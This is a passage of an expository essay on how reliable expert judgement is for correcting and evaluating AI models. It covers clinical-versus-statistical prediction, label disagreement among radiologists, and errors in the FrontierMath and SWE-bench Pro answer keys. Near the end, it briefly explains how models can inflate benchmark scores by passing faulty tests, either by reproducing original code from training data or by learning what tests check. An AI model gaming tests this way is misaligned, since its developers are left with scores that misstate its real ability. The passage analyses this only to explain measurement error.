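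Recording how confident the expert is helps developers choose how much weight to give a correction. Of the five weights in the earlier table, 2 is best if the chance of a broken link is 10 per cent, and 0.5 is best if it is 60 per cent. *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (2016) notes that methods that use expert feedback as additional training information typically don't model how reliable it is. Stated confidence also needs checking, since the people who described birds for Collins and colleagues most often entered 0 or 100. Developers could compare the confidence an expert stated in past objections with how often later tests supported them.

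Carton and colleagues tried ignoring feedback that didn't help the model, by training only on rationales from which it could already answer correctly. Accuracy fell from 71.2 to 71.0 per cent on MultiRC and by about one point on the other two tasks, possibly because fewer rationales remained to learn from.

Some corrections are easier to undo than others. Developers can immediately restore the old asthma curve in an additive model, or switch off a projection that removes one direction from a network's activations. A penalty or a set of counterexamples changes many parameters together, so unless developers keep the original model and a record of each objection, they will have to retrain to reverse one of them. Running the original and corrected models side by side, as Linhardt and colleagues suggest after pruning, would help developers decide when to switch back.

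Developers also need test data that the expert hasn't seen. Daee and colleagues point out that if users can adjust a model in response to its validation results, the validation set becomes another training set. The test data should come from the setting where the model will be used. In the two-feature problem, 100 labelled cases would usually be enough to tell whether to keep the feature. Keeping it would improve the result by 14.6 points if the link held and worsen it by 30.2 points if the link had broken, and with 100 cases the standard errors of these differences would be about 4 and 6 points.

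Detecting smaller differences requires more cases and more than one training run. If developers compare only one corrected network with one uncorrected network, they could mistake the effect of a lucky random seed for a successful correction.

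## When expert judgement is reliable

Whether developers should act on an expert's objection depends partly on $p$, the chance that a feature the expert calls a confounder really is one. Psychologists have studied experts' accuracy for about a century, but they have mostly scored experts' answers, such as predictions of whether a prisoner will reoffend, rather than their reasons. Their findings are therefore only an indirect guide to $p$.

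### Experts against simple rules

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies that compared forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the professionals had (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009).

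*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found, on parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 21 facts about each prisoner as 0 or 1, added them up, and predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. The rule was right in 86 per cent of its predictions of success and 51 per cent of its predictions of a violation. The corresponding figures were 85 and 30 per cent for one prison psychiatrist, and 80 and 51 per cent for another. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule made a prediction for everyone.

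In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared clinical judgement, in which a person weighs up the information informally, with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed procedure turns the information into an answer. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies, the clinician in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate. The gap was wide for some tasks, including diagnosing throat infections and predicting college grades and suicide attempts. In a later meta-analysis of 48 predictions, which Recht also cites, statistical methods did better in 52 per cent of cases and clinicians in 10 per cent.

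Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from the way the researchers kept score. Take all the people with the same recorded facts $x$, and let $\pi_x$ be the share of them who reoffend. Someone who has no other information and predicts reoffending for a fraction $q$ of the group will be right with probability

$$q\,\pi_x + (1-q)(1-\pi_x).$$

Expected accuracy is highest when $q$, the probability of predicting "yes", is 0 or 1, so the best policy is to predict the more common outcome for everyone in the group. If 80 per cent reoffend, always predicting "yes" is right 80 per cent of the time. A person who says "yes" in 80 per cent of cases, because each feels a little different, is right only 68 per cent of the time if those impressions are unrelated to who reoffends.

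People are inconsistent in this way. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time.

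Recht's argument depends on the future resembling the past. A rule that identified pictures of horses by their copyright tags would do very well in a contest of this kind, because any correlation that continues to hold improves a rule's score. Meehl's result is therefore good evidence that experts combine information poorly, but much weaker evidence about whether an expert can tell that a correlation will stop holding.

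### The broken leg

Meehl described the main exception himself. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the table. Meehl accepted that clinicians may be good at noticing such facts, but still wanted to score their predictions over many cases.

A few unnecessary overrides can outweigh the gain from correct ones. Suppose a broken leg keeps Glotz at home on 1 per cent of Fridays, and he goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of the others. Always predicting that he will go is right 89.1 per cent of the time. An expert who overrides this rule for every broken leg raises accuracy to 90.1 per cent. But if the expert also overrides it on another 5 per cent of Fridays, for reasons that make no difference to whether Glotz goes, accuracy falls to 86.1 per cent.

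In the American federal probation system, officers score each person they supervise on 15 factors, and the score places the person in one of four risk levels. An officer who disagrees with the level can change it with a supervisor's approval. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined the records of 259,571 people. Officers had overridden the level for 10.6 per cent of them, nearly always upwards, and the adjusted levels predicted new arrests less well than the original ones.

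About half of these overrides followed a policy, mostly one for people convicted of sex offences. Such a policy may reflect how harmful a new offence would be as well as how likely it is, so these overrides aren't a pure test of judgement. An earlier study of the same system is better evidence. It found that people whose level an officer had changed reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original level. If the officers had been spotting broken-leg cases, the rates should have differed. However, closer supervision after an override could itself have changed the rate, as extra care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

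The pattern appears in more than one country, and even where assessors aren't excessively cautious. In a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues cite, assessors lowered the risk level more often than they raised it, and prediction still got worse. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight risk tools. In studies that analysed the overridden offenders separately, the AUC for them (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it.

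This evidence all concerns offenders, and overriding a prediction isn't quite the same as correcting a model. An officer who overrides a prediction makes an exception for one person, often on an impression that nobody can check. The objection to the asthma rule, by contrast, applied to every asthmatic patient, and hospital records could confirm the reason for it.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

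Daniel Kahneman, who ran experiments in which intuition fails, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and others whose intuition works, spent several years trying to establish where they disagreed and found that they mostly didn't. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory. It follows that intuition can be skilled only if the situation provides reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them.

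1. The environment has stable regularities, so that cues which someone could in principle identify are reliably linked to what happens next. Kahneman and Klein call this high validity.
2. The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

High validity doesn't mean certainty. Poker qualifies, because a skilled player can learn which bets are favourable even though many of them lose.

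| Judgement | Are there stable cues? | Is the feedback good? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Yes | Yes, over thousands of hours of play |
| Judging whether a burning building will collapse | Very likely | Yes, over many fires |
| Noticing that a newborn has an infection | Very likely | Yes, from many sick infants |
| Picking stocks | Hardly any, since the price already reflects public information | Misleading, because some people succeed by luck |
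| Forecasting politics over many years | Hardly any | Slow, sparse and ambiguous |

James Shanteau compared occupations in 1992 and found real expertise in groups including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think it is the norm. For example, auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

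Experts don't reliably notice the limits of their skill. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt as certain as ever about the next candidate. The environment and the person's history of learning it are a better guide to whether a judgement is reliable than the person's confidence.

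Dermatologists do fairly well by that test when they diagnose melanoma, because they receive a laboratory report on the moles they remove, though they may hear little about the ones they leave. But a dermatologist who rejects a model's attribution map normally never learns whether the rejection was right, so clinical experience gives them no practice at judging a model's explanations. Developers could supply this feedback by testing each objection and telling the expert the result.

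The two conditions also help to explain Meehl's findings. Kahneman and Klein note that most tasks in the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues were noisy or complex. Formulas do better than experts on such tasks because they detect weak cues and use them consistently. They also do better on highly predictable tasks, where people fail only through lapses of attention. None of the studies found clinicians missing a strong, simple cue that the formula had detected. An expert's surprise at a strong, obvious cue is therefore a fair reason to suspect it, since someone in the field would probably have noticed a genuine one, but surprise at a weak cue means little. However, this reasoning is based on formulas whose inputs people chose, whereas a neural network can use patterns in the pixels that nobody has looked for.

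### Political forecasts and the gains from structure

Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years collecting long-term forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated specialists. In the results he published in 2005, the specialists did no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment more than the experts. They point out that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

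Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, cite it as evidence that people who use structured methods and regularly check their calibration can beat both unstructured experts and purely statistical approaches. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The later work doesn't reverse the earlier finding, because Tetlock's team selected its "superforecasters" from volunteers in a forecasting tournament for their accuracy, not their credentials, and the questions mostly concerned the next year or so.

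Structure seems to help in predicting violence too. A 2025 meta-analysis found that structured tools do better than unstructured judgement. Some of these tools calculate a score, while others have an assessor go through a fixed list of factors and then make a judgement. In one meta-analysis summarised by Palo Alto University, the two types did not differ significantly in accuracy. A formula may therefore matter less than making the expert consider the same things every time. Even so, fewer than half of the people classified as high risk by tools for violent offending went on to commit a violent offence.

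### Answers and reasons

Few of these studies measured what correction methods require from experts. It helps to distinguish four things an expert may know.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from correcting models | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Asthmatic patients with pneumonia go straight to intensive care | Consult the records |
| Causal theory | Intensive care is why they die less often | Compare outcomes under different treatment |
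| Skill at recognising cases | This follicle is primordial | Compare the expert's answers with a better measurement |
| Insight into one's own reasons | "I called it primordial because it has one layer of cells" | Change that feature and see whether the expert's answer changes |

Meehl, Grove and the studies of overrides tested people's answers about cases. But someone can be good at one kind of expertise and poor at another. Tetlock's specialists knew far more facts about politics than the newspaper readers did, but this didn't improve their forecasts.

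Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but when Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter first asked them how, they couldn't say. The researchers then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis, going back through specific incidents and probing what the nurses had noticed. This produced a list of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who knew only the adult signs might have called it a mistake for a model to rely on them.

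Kahneman and Klein report that nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. This supports the list of cues but doesn't prove it, because nurses could agree on a cue that had little to do with their success. Researchers who use these interviews don't expect people to explain their decisions accurately, and use the answers to infer how the decisions were made.

An expert's predictions can be right even when the theory behind them is wrong. A physician in the early twentieth century often had a feeling that a particular patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He was right again and again because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease himself. His record would have looked excellent to anyone who counted correct predictions, and each success strengthened his belief in his diagnostic skill. Robin Hogarth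 calls such a setting a "wicked" environment, where feedback is prompt but misleading.

Judging a reason may still be easier than producing one. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker grandmasters couldn't find some of the patterns that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw, but recognised that the idea was sound once somebody explained it. This is encouraging for explanatory interactive learning, in which the expert only has to react to the model's reasons. But a chess player can test an idea by playing out the moves, whereas a radiologist looking at a bright patch on an attribution map has no equivalent test.

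Correction methods differ in the kind of knowledge they require. Masking a copyright tag requires a simple fact about where the tags come from, while redrawing the asthma curve requires causal theory. Counterfactual knowledge distillation only requires experts to judge cases, which takes recognition skill. When experts judge cases well but can't explain how, developers should prefer methods that rely on those judgements.

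### The case for relying on experts

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that expert judgement is irreplaceable in fields with real regularities and good feedback. They say important tasks in medicine, law, finance and intelligence analysis may meet those conditions. They read Meehl's findings as a case against only unstructured judgement, and conclude that expertise is most reliable when people turn it into explicit procedures.

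Meehl limited his claim that formulas predict at least as well as clinicians to questions with a short list of possible answers. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Somebody also has to observe the patient and record what matters before a formula can use it. When no later event will show who was right, as when judging whether a news summary is neutral, people have to decide what counts as a good answer.

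Goldfarb and colleagues tested their approach on AI-written answers about the news. They interviewed senior experts about specific answers, using methods adapted from cognitive task analysis, and turned the interviews into written standards. Two other experts then applied the standards independently. Their agreement was 0.83 for classifying sources by type, 0.72 for neutrality and 0.65 for political lean, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score for political lean was just below the researchers' threshold of 0.67. An automated judge built on the standards scored 0.79 for agreement with the experts on which sources were bad. Two AI coding agents that had to devise their own standards produced judges that scored 0.03 and 0.30.

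That comparison shows that the agents couldn't guess the experts' standards, but not that the standards were right. The experts counted commercial and informal sources as bad, and the agents had seen neither this definition nor any labelled examples. The list of suitable fields is also generous, given that Shanteau had put court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among the poor performers. All five researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, which owns the method. They concede that expert consensus isn't objective truth, and that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different standards. The tests also measured only whether people and the automated judge assigned the same labels, so they can't show whether the reasons the senior experts gave in interviews had guided their judgement.

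## Expert labels and answer keys as the reference standard

Before developers can score a model against experts, someone has to turn the experts' opinions into one answer per case. The cheapest way is to ask one expert. A single radiologist supplied most of the knee readings that Koh and colleagues used for their concept bottleneck models, and nobody can tell from single readings how often a second radiologist would have disagreed. Other datasets take the majority vote of a panel. In adjudication, two people label each case and a third decides when they disagree.

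Suppose each reader has a chance $p$ of giving the answer that most experts in the field would give, and that readers judge independently. Two readers and an adjudicator then arrive at that answer with probability

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,p = p^2(3-2p).$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is 97 per cent, and a panel of five voting by majority would reach 99 per cent. For $p = 0.6$ the figures are only 65 and 68 per cent, and two separate panels of five would give different labels 43 per cent of the time. But the dataset usually contains one label per case, so someone who downloads it can't tell the easy cases from the hard ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, warn against treating an adjudicator's decision as certain. They count it as one more opinion, because another adjudicator might have decided the other way.

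Experts can also supply criteria instead of answers. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries developed the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Each conversation has about ten criteria on average, and an AI grader decides whether a model's reply meets each one, so the score depends on the grader's judgement as well as the physicians'.

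*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports two very different results for that grader. OpenAI's original validation against physicians produced F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In a later check on 197 items, the grader matched the physicians' final decision 95.9 per cent of the time. The two checks used different measures and different items, so they don't show that the grader improved. The later check was also easy, because the researchers had discarded five items with conflicting criteria and the two physicians who labelled the rest rarely needed a third to settle a disagreement.

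### The expert as oracle and as sensor

In *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that every reference standard results from choices about which sources of knowledge count, which categories to allow, what to record and who checks the result. Other choices would have produced a different standard for the same task.

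One example is a dataset from 1981 that many researchers have used to test classifiers. It labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, based on a field guide. The guide also listed mushrooms of unknown edibility, which whoever made the dataset labelled as poisonous. That is sensible for someone picking mushrooms, but if some of them are edible, a model that classifies them correctly is marked wrong. The dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were in the unknown group, so nobody can correct the labels from the dataset alone.

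The choice of categories can matter as much as the labels. Researchers trained a model to recognise 14 types of terrain on Mars, and it was 74 per cent accurate. They then merged the types into five broader ones and trained another model, which was 92 per cent accurate. Part of that gain is automatic, since confusing two types that now share a category no longer counts as an error. Högberg and colleagues say that neither set of categories is right in general. Someone choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide which distinctions matter and how accurate the model needs to be.

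Medical experts disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier assessments of the same image. For this reason, Högberg and colleagues reject the view of the expert as an oracle, who is always right, and as a sensor, which neutrally registers what is there. People who treat expert labels as the truth may hold either view.

Disagreement among radiologists is a stronger argument against treating their labels as infallible than against treating them as noisy measurements. A thermometer can give slightly different readings and still be useful, because averaging several readings removes most of the random error. A large enough panel of radiologists would solve the problem in the same way if their disagreement were only random error. But they may also disagree about what a label means. Two radiologists can see the same heart and disagree about how large it has to be to count as enlarged.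 A majority vote then picks the more popular definition, and adding more radiologists only makes it more certain which definition that is.

Högberg and colleagues answer several objections, including the view that the datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts. They reply that anyone who looks at the steps, choices and people involved will find alternatives that would have led to a different standard. This shows that a standard depends on choices, but not that all choices are equally good. Whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on how a field guide classified it. Högberg and colleagues seem to accept that some choices are better than others, since they want developers to document their choices so that the standards improve and people use them in the right places.

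They concede that more data, or more kinds of data, might make models work better in different settings, but deny that it would remove the dependence on choices. A million more mushrooms sorted by the same rule would have the same fault. To the complaint that documenting every choice is too much work, they reply that the work is necessary. They recommend building more than one standard for the same problem and comparing a model's results on each, which would at least show whether a conclusion depends on an early choice.

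They also cite a study of medical AI by Lebovitz and colleagues, which found that the reference standards contained the "know-what" of clinical practice but not the "know-how". Similarly, the horse benchmark's labels didn't record how to recognise a horse.

### Agreement as a coin toss

Elangovan and colleagues use a simple model to show how disagreement between experts limits the scores anyone can achieve. They treat the majority label as the reference standard. They assume that another expert with similar training would pick that label with probability $p$, the share of the panel that voted for it, and that the labels of different cases are independent.

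Scoring an expert on $N$ cases is then like tossing a biased coin $N$ times. The expected accuracy is $p$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, and the chance of matching the standard in at least $r$ cases is

$$\sum_{k=r}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

For 100 cases with two possible answers, this gives the following chances.

| Chance of picking the majority label | At least 50 right | At least 80 right |
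|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0.54 | 0.0000000006 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.000016 |
| 0.9 | Almost 1 | 0.99 |

If three experts out of five typically agree, another expert has practically no chance of scoring 80 per cent on a long test, however skilled they are. On a test of only ten cases, the expert has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least eight right, compared with 5 per cent for someone who guesses. A small test on contentious cases is therefore a poor measure of anyone's skill.

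Medical studies often report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of positive cases that the reader finds. If a fraction $m$ of the cases is positive according to the majority, the expected F1 is

$$\frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, the F1 is 0.90 when half of the cases are positive and 0.64 when a tenth are. It drops to 0.15 when only one case in a hundred is positive, because false alarms among the 99 negative cases far outnumber the one positive case. A competent reader can therefore be expected to have an F1 on a rare condition that would be poor on a common one.

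Elangovan and colleagues' second assumption, that the observed share of votes is close enough to the real one, is the most open to doubt. Five votes are a small sample, and a panel that splits 3 to 2 may have chosen the label that most experts would reject. Elangovan and colleagues could test this assumption on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, because its 500 test images come with labels from five radiologists and separate readings from three others.

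### What the chest X-rays showed

On images where all five radiologists on the panel agreed, the other three had an average F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.55 where the panel split 3 to 2. The 0.89 leaves out four rare findings and would be 0.71 with them included, so the drop in accuracy, from 0.95 to 0.63, is a better guide. The accuracy of 0.63 on the divided images is close to the 0.60 that the coin-toss model predicts.

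On the unanimous images, five votes out of five would imply $p = 1$ and a perfect score for everybody else, but Elangovan and colleagues used 0.97 instead. For an enlarged heart, this gives a predicted F1 of 0.71, and the radiologists achieved 0.70. However, only 3.7 per cent of those images were positive, and the prediction for such a rare finding is very sensitive to $p$; with $p = 0.99$, it would have been 0.88. The close match on rare findings is therefore weaker support for the model than it looks.

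The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and three versions of Google's Gemini on the same images. The results were clearest for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Panel's vote | Images | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | GPT-5.1's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The models appear slightly better than the radiologists on images that divided the panel, but they are 22 points worse on images where the panel agreed. Whether an image shows a pacemaker is a matter of fact, so a model's answer that contradicts five unanimous radiologists is hard to defend as a difference of opinion. Both models gave such answers on about 97 of the 345 images.

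The models' apparent lead on the divided images means little. About 58 per cent of those images were positive, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.73, the same as everyone in the top row. The radiologists were still more accurate on those images, at 67 per cent compared with 62 for Gemini 3 and 60 for GPT-5.1. Similarly, the models had a higher F1 on the images with a 4 to 1 vote because more of those images were positive.

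Averages over all 500 images can hide such a gap. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66 overall and the radiologists 0.68, but where the panel was unanimous, the model scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. Elangovan and colleagues say the overall score is misleading here. They are probably right, but only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, and the gap in accuracy on the unanimous images was 7 points, only slightly more than the 6 points over all images. The results for support devices are much better evidence that an average can hide a gap.

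The same problem affects comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on images where the panel disagreed, but worse on images where the panel was unanimous. Someone using a set of difficult images to choose between them might have picked the weaker model.

The researchers also analysed about 200,000 mammograms, each read by two doctors, with a third reading to settle disagreements. Nobody outside the panel had read these images, so the researchers simulated another doctor by drawing at random from the recorded labels. Because of how it was simulated, this doctor is always right where the first two agreed and always matches the coin-toss prediction. The mammograms therefore show how an AI model's score varies with agreement between doctors, but they don't test the assumption about human experts.

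### Why low agreement hides skill

Suppose there is a fact of the matter, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. A reader gets it right with probability $s$, the reference label is right with probability $c$, and their errors are unrelated. The reader matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$sc + (1-s)(1-c) = (1-c) + (2c-1)\,s.$$

The factor $2c-1$ shrinks every measured difference in skill. If the labels are right 97 per cent of the time, a reader who is right 95 per cent of the time scores 92 per cent, and one who is right 65 per cent of the time scores 64 per cent. If the labels are right only 60 per cent of the time, the same readers score 59 and 53 per cent, and a reader who never made a mistake would score just 60 per cent. Detecting the smaller difference between the two readers with the same confidence would take more than twenty times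 as many cases.

In practice, readers' errors are often related to errors in the labels. Radiologists learn from similar textbooks and teachers, so a reader who shares the panel's misconceptions will score higher than this formula suggests, and possibly higher than a reader without them. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that everybody makes, as when the whole commission on Clever Hans missed the head movements. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compare five AI models that grade other models, using advice to dental hygiene students, and warn that such judges can agree and still be inaccurate if they share a bias.

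A model can also match the consensus more often than individual experts do without knowing more about the disease. If 60 per cent of all radiologists would say "yes" to each of a set of images, a model that always says "yes" to them matches the majority of a new panel of five 68 per cent of the time. A single radiologist, who says "yes" to only 60 per cent of them, matches it 54 per cent of the time. This is the advantage of consistency that Recht described for simple rules. Elangovan and colleagues write that expected accuracy at $p = 0.6$ is 60 per cent for people and machines alike, but that only holds for a machine that varies its answers as experts do. They cite simulations by Richie and colleagues in which models reached an F1 of 67 per cent and people reached 57, and suggest that chance could produce such results, but consistency could also produce them.

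For tasks with two possible answers, Elangovan and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about a model from an overall score below 80 per cent. They want developers to report scores separately for each level of expert agreement, along with the number of cases, the number of experts who labelled each case and the share of positives. This is good advice for comparing models, and easy to follow if each expert's labels are already available. But the cases on which experts agree are mostly the easy ones. A hospital may want a model for the images on which its radiologists disagree, and their labels can't show how well the model performs on those images.

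### Experts who don't agree with themselves

Developers could instead pick one expert and make the model match that person. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts who had scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They adapted a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to each expert in several ways. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

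The model predicted the experts' scores poorly. Without adaptation, it matched one expert's scores 34 per cent of the time and another's only 2 per cent. No method exceeded 46 per cent for any expert. Technical validity was the easiest quality to predict and innovativeness the hardest. When the researchers edited the model's parameters, accuracy averaged 36 per cent for technical validity and 4 per cent for innovativeness.

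Lin and colleagues gave the experts a questionnaire about their background, their scoring criteria, and their reasons in a few examples, then edited the model with some or all of the answers. Adding the criteria to the background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 points, and raised it for one. Adding the reasons as well didn't help much. This fits the earlier evidence that experts can be good at judging cases and poor at explaining how they do it. However, the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have described standards they had only arrived at later. A model this small may also have had trouble using the criteria.

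About three months after the first round, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5 per cent of the scores were the same, 25 per cent had gone down by a point and 37.5 per cent had gone up by one. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, but the percentages are all multiples of an eighth. There may have been as few as eight scores, which would be too few to make the exact figures reliable. If these figures are typical, a model that had perfectly learned an expert's first set of scores would have matched the second set only 37.5 per cent of the time.

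Lin and colleagues conclude that for subjective tasks it may be better to represent a range of expert views than to imitate one person. That seems right for innovativeness, where reasonable people can want different things, but not for whether a patient has a pacemaker, which is a question of fact. Before deciding what to do about a disagreement, developers need to know whether the experts are applying different standards or some are mistaken, and they can't tell which from the labels alone.

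### Errors in answer keys

People make mistakes when they write questions and answer keys, even in mathematics and programming, where the answers don't depend on taste.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians and maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and followed up with a human review. According to the 12 June changelog entry in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42 per cent of the set. These included 19 of the 50 hardest problems, which were reputed to be the last ones AI would solve.

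Expert reviewers and the public had both missed these errors. The first FrontierMath problem that Epoch published as an example contained a formula that made no sense. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader seems to have been the first to tell the authors, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake. People had been looking at the problem to gauge how hard the benchmark was, which took much less work than checking whether the problem was correct.

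SWE-bench Pro has a different kind of error. This benchmark takes 731 programming tasks from the history of real software projects and runs tests to check whether a model's code works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that also had faults. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation that July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

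The audit began with an automated filter, which checked each task's instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two separate ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the software inspected files, ran tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They marked 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent.

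Some tests were too strict and rejected working code because they required details that the instructions didn't mention. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents and researcher did so for 4.1 per cent. An audit that relies on how models failed may be better at finding tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code.

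Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, written by one person, describes a separate audit of the whole set. It found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, with some tests requiring the exact names the original programmers had used. That range is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it doesn't include tests that are too lenient.

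If every broken task were impossible, no model could score more than about 70 per cent. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so if OpenAI's estimate is right, at least 10 points of the latest score must have come from broken tasks. Lenient tests can explain part of this. A model can also pass a test that is too strict if it supplies the missing detail by chance or reproduces the original code from its training data. Faulty tests can therefore lower the score of a model that solves the task as described, and can also inflate the score of one that has learned what the tests check for.

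OpenAI's two reviews didn't completely agree about which tasks were broken. Where the agents and researcher had named a fault, the engineers' judgement overlapped with theirs in 74 per cent of cases. Finding errors in an answer key still takes expert judgement, but that judgement was easier to check than the original key because reviewers could point to a requirement that appeared in the tests but not in the instructions.

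### Standards that depend less on opinion

Outcomes such as a death or a new arrest can serve as the reference standard instead of expert judgement. They can be recorded without relying on anyone's earlier reading of the case, but they show only what happened under the decisions people made. The deaths in the pneumonia records were real, for example, but models trained on them were still wrong about the risk from asthma.

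Outcomes are also often missing for the cases that experts miss. Suppose there are 100 melanomas among the moles in a clinic, and dermatologists remove 80 of them. The laboratory tests only the moles they remove. A model that flags the same 80 appears to have found every melanoma. If a model also finds 15 of the others, its measured accuracy doesn't improve, and if the clinic records every mole left in place as benign, those 15 count as false alarms. Following the patients for several years would correct some of this, but by then the model may be obsolete. The laboratory report also depends on judgement, since a pathologist has to interpret the tissue under a microscope.

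The recorded outcome may be only a substitute for the outcome of interest. Studies of risk scores for offenders mostly count new arrests, which depend on police activity as well as on crime. A standard based on arrests would favour a model that predicted where the police were active.

Physical measurements avoid some of these problems, because an instrument can measure every case on the same day. But Högberg and colleagues point out that people still choose the instrument, where to put it and how to process its readings. In a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, "fresh" meant that a spacecraft had photographed the spot both before and after the impact, so a crater that formed last year would not count if there was no earlier picture. The makers of public collections of MRI scans had processed the data in ways they didn't document. This made the task artificially easy, and performance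 fell by 47 per cent when researchers applied a model to newly collected scans.

A measurement can also be accurate but wrong for the model's purpose. A ruler can measure the width of the gap in a knee joint without a radiologist's opinion, but a patient may care more about how much the knee hurts. For this reason, some researchers have used pain reports in place of radiologists' grades.

Machine-checked proof comes closest to removing opinion. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a program checks every step. If a proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Epoch AI uses Lean for a set of 68 open problems because, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, checking ordinary written proofs from many AI systems takes too much labour.

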